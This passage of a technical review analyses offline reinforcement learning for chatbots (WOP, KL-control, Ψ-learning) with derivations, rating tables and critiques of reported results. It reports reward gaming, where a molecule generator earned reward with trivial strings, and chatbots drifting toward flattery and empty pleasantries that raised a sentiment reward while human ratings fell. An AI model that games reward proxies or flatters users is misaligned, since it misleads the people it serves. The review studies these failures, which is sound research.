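Jaques and colleagues also tested their complete method, Way Off-Policy (WOP), on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm upwards. They first trained an ordinary online Q-learner for 20,000 steps, recorded its experience and trained the offline methods on the recording, repeating each experiment with 50 random seeds. They varied the data in four ways:

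- **Full buffer:** all 20,000 steps, from the first random moves to competent play.
- **Concurrent:** a moving window of 1,000 steps, in the order the online learner experienced them.
- **Expert demonstrator:** only experience from the fully trained learner.
- **Noisy demonstrator:** experience from a learner that acted at random 30% of the time.

In CartPole, WOP consistently outperformed Batch Q, DBCQ, plain imitation and the policy that produced the data. Imitation copied the demonstrator's mistakes when the data were noisy. DBCQ matched or beat imitation and Batch Q in all conditions, but noisy data also hurt its performance because it samples candidate actions from a model trained to imitate the demonstrator.

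Batch Q failed on the expert data, much as the passive Hopper agent had. An expert rarely lets the pole fall, so the data contain little evidence about which moves are bad. Chat data could have the same problem if a developer kept only the best conversations, because that would remove most of the evidence that users react poorly to nonsense.

These experiments support the general idea of combining reward with a prior, but they are a weak test of the chatbot method. CartPole has only two actions, and in the earlier example the maximum of two noisy estimates is too high by about 0.6, compared with 4.0 for the maximum of 20,000 estimates. The CartPole experiments also used a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.5. Jaques and colleagues weighted the two parts of the KL term separately and used different learning rules for the two tasks.

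### WOP among the offline methods of its time

Several groups worked on extrapolation error in 2018 and 2019, and most kept the new policy close to the data. BCQ limits the candidate actions. BEAR, by Kumar and colleagues, trains a separate policy network and uses a statistical measure called maximum mean discrepancy to limit the network's distance from a model of the logged actions. BRAC, from late 2019, generalized this approach and compared several such measures, including KL divergence.

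WOP differs from BCQ and BEAR mainly in that it kept the chatbots close to a language model trained on Reddit conversations, whereas BCQ and BEAR stay close to a model of the log. Training on Reddit captured far more about English than 45,000 replies could. But a sentence can be normal on Reddit and still be missing from the log, in which case its Q-value is a guess. Staying near the language model therefore protects fluency more reliably than it protects the accuracy of the reward estimates. The sentences in the log overlapped to some extent with those the language model considered likely, because the bots that produced the log had learned from the same Reddit conversations or from film dialogue.

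Researchers have continued to train chatbots offline. *CHAI*, by Verma, Fu and colleagues, applied offline reinforcement learning to chatbots that carry out specific tasks, since trial and error with real people is expensive. The more recent *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, 2025) uses an approach closer to imitation, in which the model learns from logged answers, with more weight on those that earned higher rewards. This method doesn't need a value for every word that the log left out.

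## KL-control: rewarding the model while holding it near its pretrained prior

KL-control uses the language model's probabilities when choosing each word, whereas DBCQ used them only to propose candidate words. It penalizes the chatbot for every improbable word, so such a word is worth choosing only if the reward it brings outweighs the penalty.

Jaques and colleagues define the goal for a whole conversation, τ. They look for the policy *q* that maximizes

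E[r(τ)]/c − D_KL[q(τ)‖p(τ)],

where E[r(τ)] is the average total reward and *p* is the prior. The constant *c* sets the exchange rate: *c* units of reward pay for one nat of divergence.

### From whole conversations to single words

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its words, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The divergence therefore splits into one term per word, log π(a|s) − log p(a|s), averaged over the conversations that the policy produces. The user's own words add nothing to it, because the chatbot doesn't choose them and they have the same probability on both sides. So each of the chatbot's words contributes

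r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s).

The middle term, log p, favours words that are likely under the prior. It is 0 for a word with a probability of 1, −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and −11.5 for a probability of 0.00001.

The last term, −log π, keeps the policy's word choices varied. Its average over those choices is the policy's entropy, which is zero if the policy always picks the same word and 2.3 if it chooses evenly among ten. Without this term, the best policy would pick the top-scoring word every time. Jaques and colleagues wanted to avoid that because dialogue models tend to end up giving the same few dull replies.

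When the policy matches the prior, the two terms cancel, leaving only the reward. If it gives a word twice its prior probability, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each time it uses the word.

If the prior gave every word the same probability, log p would be constant and would not affect the choice. The objective would then reward only task performance and variety, which is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, treats this as a special case of the same KL-regularized objective.

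### The best policy for a single choice

Suppose the chatbot makes one choice and the conversation ends. It needs the probabilities π(a) that maximize the average of r(a)/c + log p(a) − log π(a). Define

π*(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/c) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) exp(r(a)/c).

Taking logarithms gives r(a)/c + log p(a) = log π*(a) + log Z. Substituting this into the average turns the objective into log Z − D_KL[π‖π*]. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

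The best policy multiplies each prior probability by exp(r/c) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the original model toward high-reward responses.

For an invented example, treat a whole reply as one choice. A user has mentioned a long day at work, and the chatbot can answer in three ways:

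| Reply | Prior | Reward | Policy, c = 2 | Policy, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i see" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| "what happened?" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.012 |
| "oh no! tell me everything" | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.983 |

When *c* is 2, the factors exp(r/c) are 1, 1.65 and 7.39. The third reply becomes five times as likely as before, but the dull first reply is still the most common. The average reward rises from 0.45 to 1.28, and the divergence is 0.24 nats. When *c* is 0.5, the third factor is about 2,981 and the third reply has a probability of 98%. The average reward is 3.94 and the divergence is 2.87 nats.

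A garbled reply with a prior probability of 0.00001 would need an r/c of ln 70,000, or about 11, to become as likely as "i see". That requires a reward of about 22 when *c* is 2, far above any other reward in the table, but only 5.6 when *c* is 0.5. How well the penalty keeps out gibberish therefore depends on how large the rewards, including mistaken ones, can get relative to *c*.

### Which way c works

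A larger *c* weakens the reward, since the objective divides the reward by *c*. The group set *c* to 2, but the appendix to the 2020 paper describes this number as the "weight placed on RL reward", which suggests that a larger value strengthens the reward. If the code multiplied the reward by 2, *c* in the formula would be 0.5, and the third reply in the example would have a probability of 98% rather than 25%.

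The formula is probably right and the description imprecise. In the group's earlier work on melodies, which uses the same formula, raising *c* made the output more probable under the original model. But a value of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The exchange scored earlier had a total reward of 0.31 with the 2020 weights. If that reward entered the formula once, without rescaling, it would make the reply only 17% more likely relative to a reply with no reward.

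### Ψ-learning: looking beyond the next word

Nobody can list every possible reply and multiply its probability by exp(r/c), so the chatbot has to work word by word, and a word's value depends on what can follow it. Let V(s) be the highest total the chatbot can expect from state *s*, and let

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log p(a|s) + γV(s′)

be the total for choosing word *a*, before adding that word's own −log π. In each state, the policy should maximize the average of Ψ(s, a) − log π(a|s). This is the single-choice problem again, with Ψ in place of r/c + log p, so the solution has the same form:

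π(a|s) = exp Ψ(s, a) / Σ exp Ψ(s, a′), and V(s) = log Σ exp Ψ(s, a′).

Putting this V into the definition of Ψ gives the equation behind Ψ-learning, which is also known as soft Q-learning:

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′).

Training is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the target includes log p and uses a log-sum-exp instead of the Bellman equation's maximum.

For the three replies above, with *c* at 2, the values of Ψ are −0.36, −0.89 and −1.00, and their log-sum-exp, V, is 0.39. If none of the replies earned a reward, V would be ln(0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05), which is zero. So V measures how much better the chatbot can do than if it talked exactly like the prior.

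This makes the targets much less sensitive to errors. In the earlier example, overrating "pharmacist" raised the target for the previous word by 1.4. If the prior gives "pharmacist" a probability of 0.00001 in that position, overrating it by 3 raises the log-sum-exp by about 0.0002 and the target by about 0.0001. For the 20,000 worthless words, the maximum was too high by 4.0 on average. The log-sum-exp is too high by only about 0.5 if the prior spreads its probability evenly over the words, and by less if it favours a few of them.

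These calculations assume that the network has the right log p for every word, but training supplies log p only for logged words. For other words, the network relies on its starting weights and on generalization. A pretrained language model is a good starting point because it already outputs log p, apart from a constant at each position, and log p is the correct value of Ψ when all rewards are zero. But as training changes the weights, no term in the loss directly pulls the probabilities of unlogged words back toward the prior.

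Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the word-by-word penalties add up to the divergence of the whole reply when the discount is 1. The chatbots used 0.5, so when the model chooses a word, the penalty for that word counts in full, but the penalty for a word three places later counts for only an eighth. Training therefore strongly discourages unlikely words but does little to discourage a sentence opening that only unlikely words can complete.

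Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots with two versions of KL-control. KL-control Ψ uses the equation above. KL-control Q adds the same two terms to the reward but keeps the ordinary maximum.

### Sequence Tutor and its roots in control theory

The idea of paying for departures from a default behavior comes from stochastic optimal control, the study of how to steer systems that are partly random. The group cites Emanuel Todorov's 2007 work on "linearly-solvable" decision problems and 2012 papers by Hilbert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and their colleagues. The word "linearly" refers to a convenient property of the equations. With no discount, writing z(s) for exp V(s) gives

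z(s) = Σ p(a|s) exp(r/c) z(s′),

which is linear in *z* and has no maximum to compute. Kappen and Rawlik connected control with statistical inference. The best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with *p* as the prior belief and exp(r/c) in the role of the evidence.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought this to pretrained neural networks that generate sequences. They compared three ways of using the prior:

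- **Q-learning with a log-prior reward** adds log p to the reward and leaves out −log π. The best policy under this objective always makes the same choice in a given state, so they restored some variety after training by sampling in proportion to the exponentials of the Q-values.
- **Ψ-learning** follows the derivation above. In Rawlik's original version, the prior was the policy from the previous round of training. That keeps each step small but lets the policy move any distance over many steps. *Sequence Tutor* uses a frozen network instead.
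- **G-learning** separates the prior from the part the network has to learn, by writing Ψ(s, a) = log p(a|s) + G(s, a). The policy is then proportional to p(a|s) exp G(s, a). The original method, by Fox, Pakman and Tishby, used a uniform prior to reduce overestimation.

Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same solution in theory. In practice, G-learning uses the exact prior probability whenever it picks a word, while a Ψ-network has to learn that probability. This should help G-learning in offline training, where most possible word choices never appear in the data, but the chatbot papers don't report testing it.

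The first test was melodies. Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules from a textbook on composition, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. Software could score any melody by these rules, so the network could try out its own notes during training. The chatbots had no such opportunity. The results below come from 100,000 melodies per model, with *c* at 0.5:

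| Measure | Original network | Log-prior Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

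The size of the reward or penalty for a rule largely determined how well the networks learned it. The reward function subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note, and such notes nearly disappeared. It added only 3 points for a melody with a single highest or lowest note, and the networks made little progress on that rule.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone, with no prior. Its notes had an average log probability of −3.65 under the original network, a probability of 0.026, which is about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. All three methods with a prior scored higher. G-learning's notes were the most probable of the three, but over a quarter of them were out of key, which almost never happened with the original network. A network can start making a particular mistake and still have a high average probability, because many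 very predictable notes can make up for some very unlikely ones.

In 192 pairwise ratings, listeners recruited online preferred the melodies from all three methods to those of the original network. They also preferred log-prior Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning, with no significant difference between the first two. These ratings support using a prior but give little reason to think the −log π term was necessary, because log-prior Q-learning did just as well without it.

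In the second test, the network generated molecules, written as strings of characters, and was rewarded for validity and for properties useful in drugs. Ψ-learning raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8% and made the molecules easier to synthesize, but their overall score for resembling drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties because the network could earn reward by writing just "N" or a long run of carbon atoms. Even then, it favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Carbon is very common in the training data, so using more of it drew only a small penalty for departing from the prior.

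Brown and colleagues have since returned to learning values for individual words, this time for RLHF. Their method has the same best policy as the derivation above and, like G-learning, uses the exact prior probabilities. They store the value estimates in the language model, computing each from the ratio of a word's trained probability to its original one. On summaries and single-turn dialogue, with a model of about a billion parameters, the method raised the reward as much as PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated its answers above PPO's, though the comparison used only 32 prompts from each dataset.

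### Averaging several priors

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues also tried a prior that combined several of the chatbots that had produced the logged conversations. Each word's probability was a weighted average of its probabilities under those models. The weights could reflect each model's quality or its share of the logged data. Scott Fujimoto, who had developed BCQ, suggested the averaging.

Suppose one of 40 equally weighted models gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the others give it almost none. The average is 0.0025, so the penalty for using the word is 6.0 nats. Under a single prior that gave it a probability of 0.00001, the penalty would be 11.5 nats. Averaging therefore lowers the penalty on phrases in the log. If each model is weighted by its share of the data, the prior becomes roughly a model of the log. This brings the method closer to BCQ and should keep the policy nearer to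 phrases whose outcomes the log contains.

The drawback is that the average includes weaker chatbots. It also mixes models one word at a time, so a reply can begin like film dialogue and continue like a Reddit post with little penalty. The 2020 paper uses a single pretrained model as the prior.

### Training settings and measured divergence

For the 2020 chatbots, Jaques and colleagues used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001. After each update, the target network moved 0.5% of the way toward the trained network. They used a loss that grows only linearly for large errors and limited the size of each update, so a few extreme targets could not dominate training.

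The paper reports training each model for 2,000 epochs in about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with six hours for the original language model. If an epoch meant one pass through the data, as it normally does, this would require almost 1,600 updates per second, which is implausible for a model of this size. An "epoch" was probably a single batch, in which case training covered the log about 1.4 times. The reinforcement learning was therefore a short adjustment to an existing model, which by itself limits how far the model can move from its pretrained prior.

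The group also chose the stopping point by hand. Members compared three saved versions of each chatbot by talking to them, and kept the versions from epoch 1,600 for KL-control Q and epoch 1,800 for KL-control Ψ. Human selection, as well as the algorithm, therefore contributed to the quality of the final chatbots.

The CartPole and Acrobot experiments used a different objective, which multiplied log p by 0.5 and −log π by 0.1. For a single choice, with *c* set to 1, the policy that maximizes reward plus these terms is proportional to p⁵ exp(10r). With no reward, a prior of 0.7 against 0.3 would become about 0.99 against 0.01, so the penalty exaggerates the differences between the prior's probabilities instead of preserving them. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the results from those tasks to the chatbots.

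Jaques and colleagues found that chatbots trained with KL-control stayed closer to the prior throughout training than those trained without it. Since the objective directly penalizes divergence, this mainly confirms that the penalty worked as intended on the group's data. The effect was also easy to see in the chatbots' language. Given the same greeting that Batch Q had answered with garbled questions, a KL-control chatbot wished the user a great day in a grammatical sentence.

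## What happened when people talked to the trained chatbots

People who talked to the chatbots preferred those trained with KL-control to those trained with Batch Q or DBCQ. They also reacted a little more warmly to the KL-control bots than to the baseline, the pretrained language model without any reinforcement learning. But they rated the baseline highest in both trials, although Jaques and colleagues left it out of their 2019 results table.

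### The two trials

The 2019 trial collected 718 ratings from 90 crowdworkers, who talked to each bot for at least three turns. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each bot. Each worker in 2020 rated seven or eight bots, and each bot received 40 ratings. That implies 15 bots, of which an average worker met half. (The rating tables list 14. The other was probably the enlarged baseline, VHRED-EI, which appears in a plot of sentiment scores.)

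The workers could type whatever they liked. Jaques and colleagues argue that this tests generalization better than the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where researchers often test an agent in the same game it trained on.

After each chat, the workers rated the bot on neural.chat's five scales, for a possible total of 5 to 35. No bot in either trial reached 20, the total for a middling score on every scale.

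The group also computed two scores from the chats. One summed the up and down votes on individual replies. The other, "human reward", measured how positively users reacted, based on their sentiment and laughter. Both are z-scores, so zero is average.

### KL-control against the other offline methods

All the reinforcement learning bots in this comparison trained on the same weighted mixture of rewards. These are the average ratings from 2020, with 95% confidence intervals for the totals:

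| Chatbot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| KL-control Q | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL-control Ψ | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| DBCQ | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| Batch Q, lowest of five estimates | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
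| Batch Q | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |

Batch Q's diversity score of 1.15 was close to the lowest possible, as expected from a bot that only asked questions. DBCQ had the highest diversity of the five trained bots and the lowest fluency, which fits its nearly random replies.

Jaques and colleagues compared the KL-control bots with the other trained bots using an analysis of variance, which checks whether group averages differ by more than the scatter of individual ratings would explain. They found the KL-control bots significantly better (F = 7.328, p < 0.005), but printed an "x" where the degrees of freedom should be. The same comparison in 2019 gave F = 4.781 and p < 0.05.

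KL-control clearly beat Batch Q in both trials, but its advantage over DBCQ is less certain in the 2020 trial. KL-control Q led DBCQ by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of about 2.0 if the ratings are treated as independent, and KL-control Ψ led it by only 1.1. In 2019 the leads were 3.4 and 4.1 points, with margins of about 2.4, so the two trials together favour KL-control over DBCQ fairly strongly.

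Of the two versions of KL-control, the Ψ version did slightly better in 2019 and the Q version did slightly better in 2020, but both differences are well within the margin of error. Listeners in the earlier melody experiments also had no significant preference between the corresponding methods.

Taking the lowest of five value estimates did little to improve Batch Q. Fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 in the 2020 ratings, although Jaques and colleagues wrote that the method modestly improved it. Fluency had risen slightly in the 2019 ratings, from 2.36 to 2.46, so the claim may be left over from the earlier draft.

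### People preferred the baseline

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their bots had not improved on the prior's quality ratings, but readers couldn't see how large the gap was. The appendix to the 2020 paper reprints the 2019 ratings and adds the missing baseline, which scored 18.59, compared with 14.67 for the best reinforcement learning bot trained on the mixture.

| Chatbot | Total, 2019 | Votes, 2019 | User reactions, 2019 | Total, 2020 | Votes, 2020 | User reactions, 2020 |
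|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.59 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q, lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

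(Batch Q's five ratings for 2019 add up to 10.92, so its printed total of 11.91 is probably a mistake.)

The baseline led the best KL-control bot by 3.9 points in each trial, with a margin of error of about 2.5. Its lead is therefore about as well established as KL-control's lead over the weaker methods. The baseline is also unlikely to have drawn unusually generous raters. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had different people rate the same two kinds of model, the five ratings totaled about 17.4 for the plain version and 18.2 for the enlarged one.

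A reader could easily miss this result because the abstract of the 2020 paper mentions the improvement over other offline methods but not the comparison with the baseline. Jaques and colleagues report the lower ratings later, in a passage about repetition, and return to them in the discussion.

### Warmer reactions, lower ratings

KL-control raised the measure that training was meant to raise. In 2020, the Ψ bot's users had a reaction score of 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the baseline's users. The difference was much smaller in 2019, when the scores were 0.03 for the Ψ bot and −0.05 for the baseline.

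These differences are hard to assess because the rating tables give no margins of error for the reaction scores. If the z-scores describe whole conversations, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.29 between two groups of 40. If they describe single messages, the evidence is stronger, though messages from the same person aren't independent.

The bots also rank very differently by reaction score than by rating. In 2020, Batch Q's users reacted slightly more positively than the baseline's (0.01 against −0.04), but the total rating they gave was barely half the baseline's. Across the six bots, votes correlate with total ratings at above 0.9 in both trials, while user reactions correlate with total ratings at about −0.5 in 2019 and 0.2 in 2020.

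Six bots are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the same people supplied both votes and ratings. Still, votes were clearly a much better guide than user reactions to which bots people liked. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found that, among ordinary chatbots, more positive sentiment from users went with higher ratings. That relationship may have weakened once training started to push sentiment up.

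A bot trained only to sound positive expressed more positive sentiment than the baseline, and its users wrote more positive messages in return. Of the eight bots trained on single rewards in 2020, it had the highest reaction score, 0.14, and the lowest total rating, 12.05. People tend to answer a friendly message in a friendly way, even if they don't find the conversation very good.

### Why the ratings fell

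Jaques and colleagues suggest that their log was too small, and that the bots therefore learned to stick to a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards, which made them repeat themselves. Their measurements support the claim about repetition, since every kind of reinforcement learning bot repeated itself more than the baseline, both within replies and across conversations. Diversity also had the largest gap in ratings, accounting for 1.4 of the 3.85 points between the baseline and KL-control Q.

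Almost two-thirds of the gap remains, of which fluency accounts for 0.95 points and empathy for 0.80. The loss of fluency is a problem for KL-control, whose penalty was supposed to preserve the baseline's command of English. The penalty may have been too weak relative to the reward, and it acted only indirectly on words missing from the log.

More data alone may not have solved the problem. The 2020 log was about three times as large as the 2019 one, but the gap between the baseline and the best KL-control bot barely changed, from 3.92 to 3.85 points. The comparison is imperfect because the group also changed the base model and the rewards. Even the larger log was also small for a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

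Their other explanation is that the rewards don't fully capture what makes a conversation good. The evidence for this is stronger, because user reactions and ratings moved in opposite directions. Jaques and colleagues had said in 2019 that the reward was an imperfect proxy for quality, and in 2020 they suggested looking for rewards that span many turns. But with a discount of 0.5 per word, their algorithm would have learned very little from such a reward.

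They also argue that lower ratings can be acceptable, because a company might want a bot that is always polite and appropriate even if some users find it less interesting to talk to. That is reasonable for a customer service bot, but the rewards in this project were meant to reflect users' own enjoyment.

### Training on one reward at a time

An offline log has the advantage that researchers can invent a new reward afterwards, score the old conversations with it and train another bot. The group used this to compare individual rewards, training each bot with the full WOP method:

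| Reward | Quality, 2019 | Total, 2019 | Quality, 2020 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low repetition by the bot | – | – | 2.48 | 15.48 |
| User sentiment | 2.47 | 15.40 | 2.60 | 14.40 |
| Word overlap | – | – | 2.58 | 14.60 |
| Manual votes | 2.14 | 13.00 | 2.53 | 14.53 |
| User laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 | 2.53 | 14.28 |
| Questions | 2.29 | 14.71 | 2.43 | 14.05 |
| Words elicited | 2.11 | 13.70 | – | – |
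| Sentiment transition | 2.02 | 13.60 | – | – |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | 13.57 | – | – |
| Similarity of meaning | 1.93 | 12.43 | 2.05 | 12.85 |
| Bot sentiment | – | – | 1.90 | 12.05 |

Jaques and colleagues write that rewarding user sentiment produced the highest-quality bot, and later that minimizing repetition gave the best quality overall. Both statements are true of their 2020 ratings, because the user sentiment bot scored highest on the single question about quality and the low-repetition bot had the highest total across all five questions.

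Neither lead means much, because the trials were too small to rank these rewards. User sentiment led word overlap by 0.02 points and manual votes by 0.07, while the intervals extend about half a point in each direction. The totals have intervals of about two points. If all eight bots from 2020 had been equally good, chance would still have separated the best from the worst by about 2.9 points on average, given this much scatter and 40 ratings per bot. The actual difference was 3.4. For 2019, the difference expected from chance was 2.4 points and the actual difference was 3.0.

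Bots trained for similarity of meaning did poorly in both 2019 and 2020, which is somewhat more informative than a result from one year. The bot trained for user sentiment ranked first in 2019 but fourth by total rating in 2020. The 2019 bot trained for conversation length was rated close to average, but the rating tables don't include how long people talked to it, so they can't show whether the reward made conversations longer.

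The low-repetition bot was a surprising winner, because it was rewarded only for not repeating words, yet people rated its diversity at 2.95, more than a point below the baseline. Its high total came mainly from fluency (3.78) and empathy (3.65). That total was only half a point below the baseline's, too small a gap for the 2020 trial to show which bot was better. In 2019, even the best single-reward bot was 3.2 points behind the baseline, which is a clear difference.

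In 2020, all eight single-reward bots also scored higher than the KL-control Ψ bot trained on the mixture, which scored 11.30. In 2019, only two of eight did. One possible reason is that users seldom laughed or voted, so rewards based on those events may have changed the model very little, leaving it closer to the baseline that people liked. The group didn't publish the KL divergence of these bots, which would help check this. However, user sentiment is available for every message, and the bot trained on it did about as well as the others.

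### Did implicit signals beat votes?

Jaques and colleagues state in the caption to their 2020 results that "Manual votes are outperformed by implicit signals", but by total rating this was true only of the two bots trained for low repetition and word overlap. The bot trained on votes came third of eight, with 14.53. The bots trained on user sentiment and laughter, the only other rewards that depended directly on how users reacted, scored slightly lower.

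The 2019 ratings give more support to the claim that user sentiment is a better reward than votes. The chatbot rewarded for user sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than the one rewarded for votes, with a margin of error of about 2.2. With both trials combined, the difference was about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.8. User sentiment may be the better reward, but these trials don't establish that.

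Jaques and colleagues also note that the bot trained to earn upvotes didn't get more of them than the others, and had the second-lowest vote score of the eight. They attribute this to sparse data, since people voted too rarely even though the instructions encouraged it. But the bots trained on user sentiment and laughter also had lower reaction scores (0.05 and 0.01) than the bots trained to ask questions (0.09) or to sound positive (0.14).

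Later evidence from larger systems confirms that explicit feedback is rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) analyses conversations between software developers and the assistant Cider Chat. Developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The sentiment of their messages could serve as feedback in every conversation where the developer wrote more than once, which was about 67% of conversations.

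*UXBench* (2026) reports an even larger difference. In 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, users clicked "dislike" 65 times. Simple rules found 10,337 cases of users repeating a request, 4,773 of users rephrasing one, and about 1,100 of users complaining, dismissing a reply or apparently skimming one.

These counts measure how often a signal is available, but not how reliable it is. People sometimes repeat a request because they liked the answer and want another version. The rules in *UXBench* also came from studying the turns around explicit dislikes, so the rare clicks were still needed to interpret the common behavior. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looks for implicit feedback in two large public chat logs and concludes that it is useful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

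### How far to trust the ratings

The workers were paid and had to complete a minimum number of turns. Leaving is one of the main ways people show that they dislike a chatbot, but someone who must stay for six turns may instead remain polite until the end. That would make user sentiment a weaker guide to their opinion.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that some annotators gave significantly higher scores on average than others, and they checked their results by adjusting for each person's average. The 2020 trial had the same issue because any two bots had partly different raters, but its published totals are averages without this adjustment.

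The researchers chose the reward weights and the saved version of each bot based on their own chats with the bots. This probably helped the reinforcement learning bots, so it can't explain why the baseline won. It may have favored KL-control over the other methods, because all the bots shared the same weights and the researchers picked weights that produced the behavior they wanted.

No independent group seems to have repeated the human trials. The closest to a replication is *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, which has several of the same authors and used the same platform, neural.chat. Its two studies used 100 workers in total. In the study of training methods, the offline Ψ-learning bot came last of six, with a total of 11.17 on four of the five scales, compared with 14.27 for the VHRED baseline. The best bot scored 14.49. It learned by talking to a fixed copy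 of itself, and its training adjusted the vector behind each whole reply as well as the individual words. So reinforcement learning on similar rewards doesn't have to lower people's ratings, though without margins of error, the small lead over the baseline may be chance.

Workers in these studies could talk for as long as they liked after three turns. Their chats with the offline bot were slightly longer on average than those with the baseline (11.44 versus 10.94), even though the offline bot got lower ratings. The longest chats, averaging 12.98, were with a bot that had learned to ask the same question over and over. Its quality rating of 2.39 was the lowest among the ten bots trained on single rewards.

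Work from outside the group has tested parts of the method, mostly with automatic measures. *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (2022) trained chatbots on the same Reddit conversations. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, had an average user sentiment of −0.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with KL-control. KL-control also made its text more predictable to a separate language model, a rough sign of better English. In the human trials, too, chatbots trained with the KL penalty did much better than those trained without it.

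*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (2023) reported less favourable results. It rewarded bots for the sentiment of a simulated user over five turns, again with the Reddit and Cornell data. Methods based on the KL penalty and on pessimistic value estimates "struggled to achieve satisfactory performance", possibly because they made the bots too cautious. That system applied the penalty to a compressed representation of the reply instead of to each word, so this isn't a direct test of WOP. A simple method that considered only the user's next reaction did about as well as the best offline algorithm, which suggests the algorithms gained little from planning ahead.

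## The drift toward pleasantries, flattery and questions

In 2020, Jaques and colleagues presented an exchange with one of the KL-control chatbots as an example of plausible language that gets a positive response from people. A user wrote "hey, what's up?" and the bot answered, "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best." The user thanked it and called this "very sweet". The bot continued, "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people." The paper prints this exchange next to Batch Q's garbled questions.

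Both replies are grammatical and friendly, but the first answers a greeting with a goodbye, and the second has nothing to do with the user's thanks. A KL-control bot in the 2019 preprint similarly wrote "glad to see you".

In ingratiating drift, training for reward moves a chatbot toward replies that are still fluent but more cheerful, complimentary, supportive or likely to ask questions. Drift is relative to the model before this training, so a chatbot that was always this friendly hasn't drifted.

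### Gibberish, flattery and false agreement

The ingratiating bots were more fluent than Batch Q, but Batch Q also told people "that sounds so exciting" and "you are so good for you". The rewards seem to have pulled both kinds of bot toward the same friendly vocabulary, and the KL penalty made the result readable. This fluency also makes the problem harder to spot. A developer who reads "where did you say to me?" knows at once that something is wrong, but could easily mistake "i wish you the best" for a success.

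Flattery is also different from agreeing with a false claim, although people call both sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines the two separately. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's incorrect claim, such as that 18 − 12 = 5. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user directly ("You are fantastic"), whether or not the user's claim is correct.

Ingratiating drift includes this kind of praise, as well as good cheer, sympathy and questions, which need not be flattering. It doesn't include false agreement. The neural.chat chatbots probably had few opportunities for that, because people in the published samples talk about their hobbies, jobs and moods, where there is seldom a correct answer.

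The chatbots' compliments also differ from those of current models. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise from language models is for things users have produced, such as a piece of writing. The compliments that Jaques and colleagues looked for were mainly about the person, such as "you are beautiful", and their users gave the chatbots little else to praise.

### Counting friendly phrases

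Jaques and colleagues noticed the change in tone after training, then wrote lists of phrases and measured the change by checking whether replies contained them. The 2019 preprint lists polite, supportive and cheerful phrases, and the 2020 paper adds compliments. These measures were not part of the reward.

| List | Some of its phrases | An invented reply that would also count |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "no worries", "please", "have a great day" | "please stop talking" |
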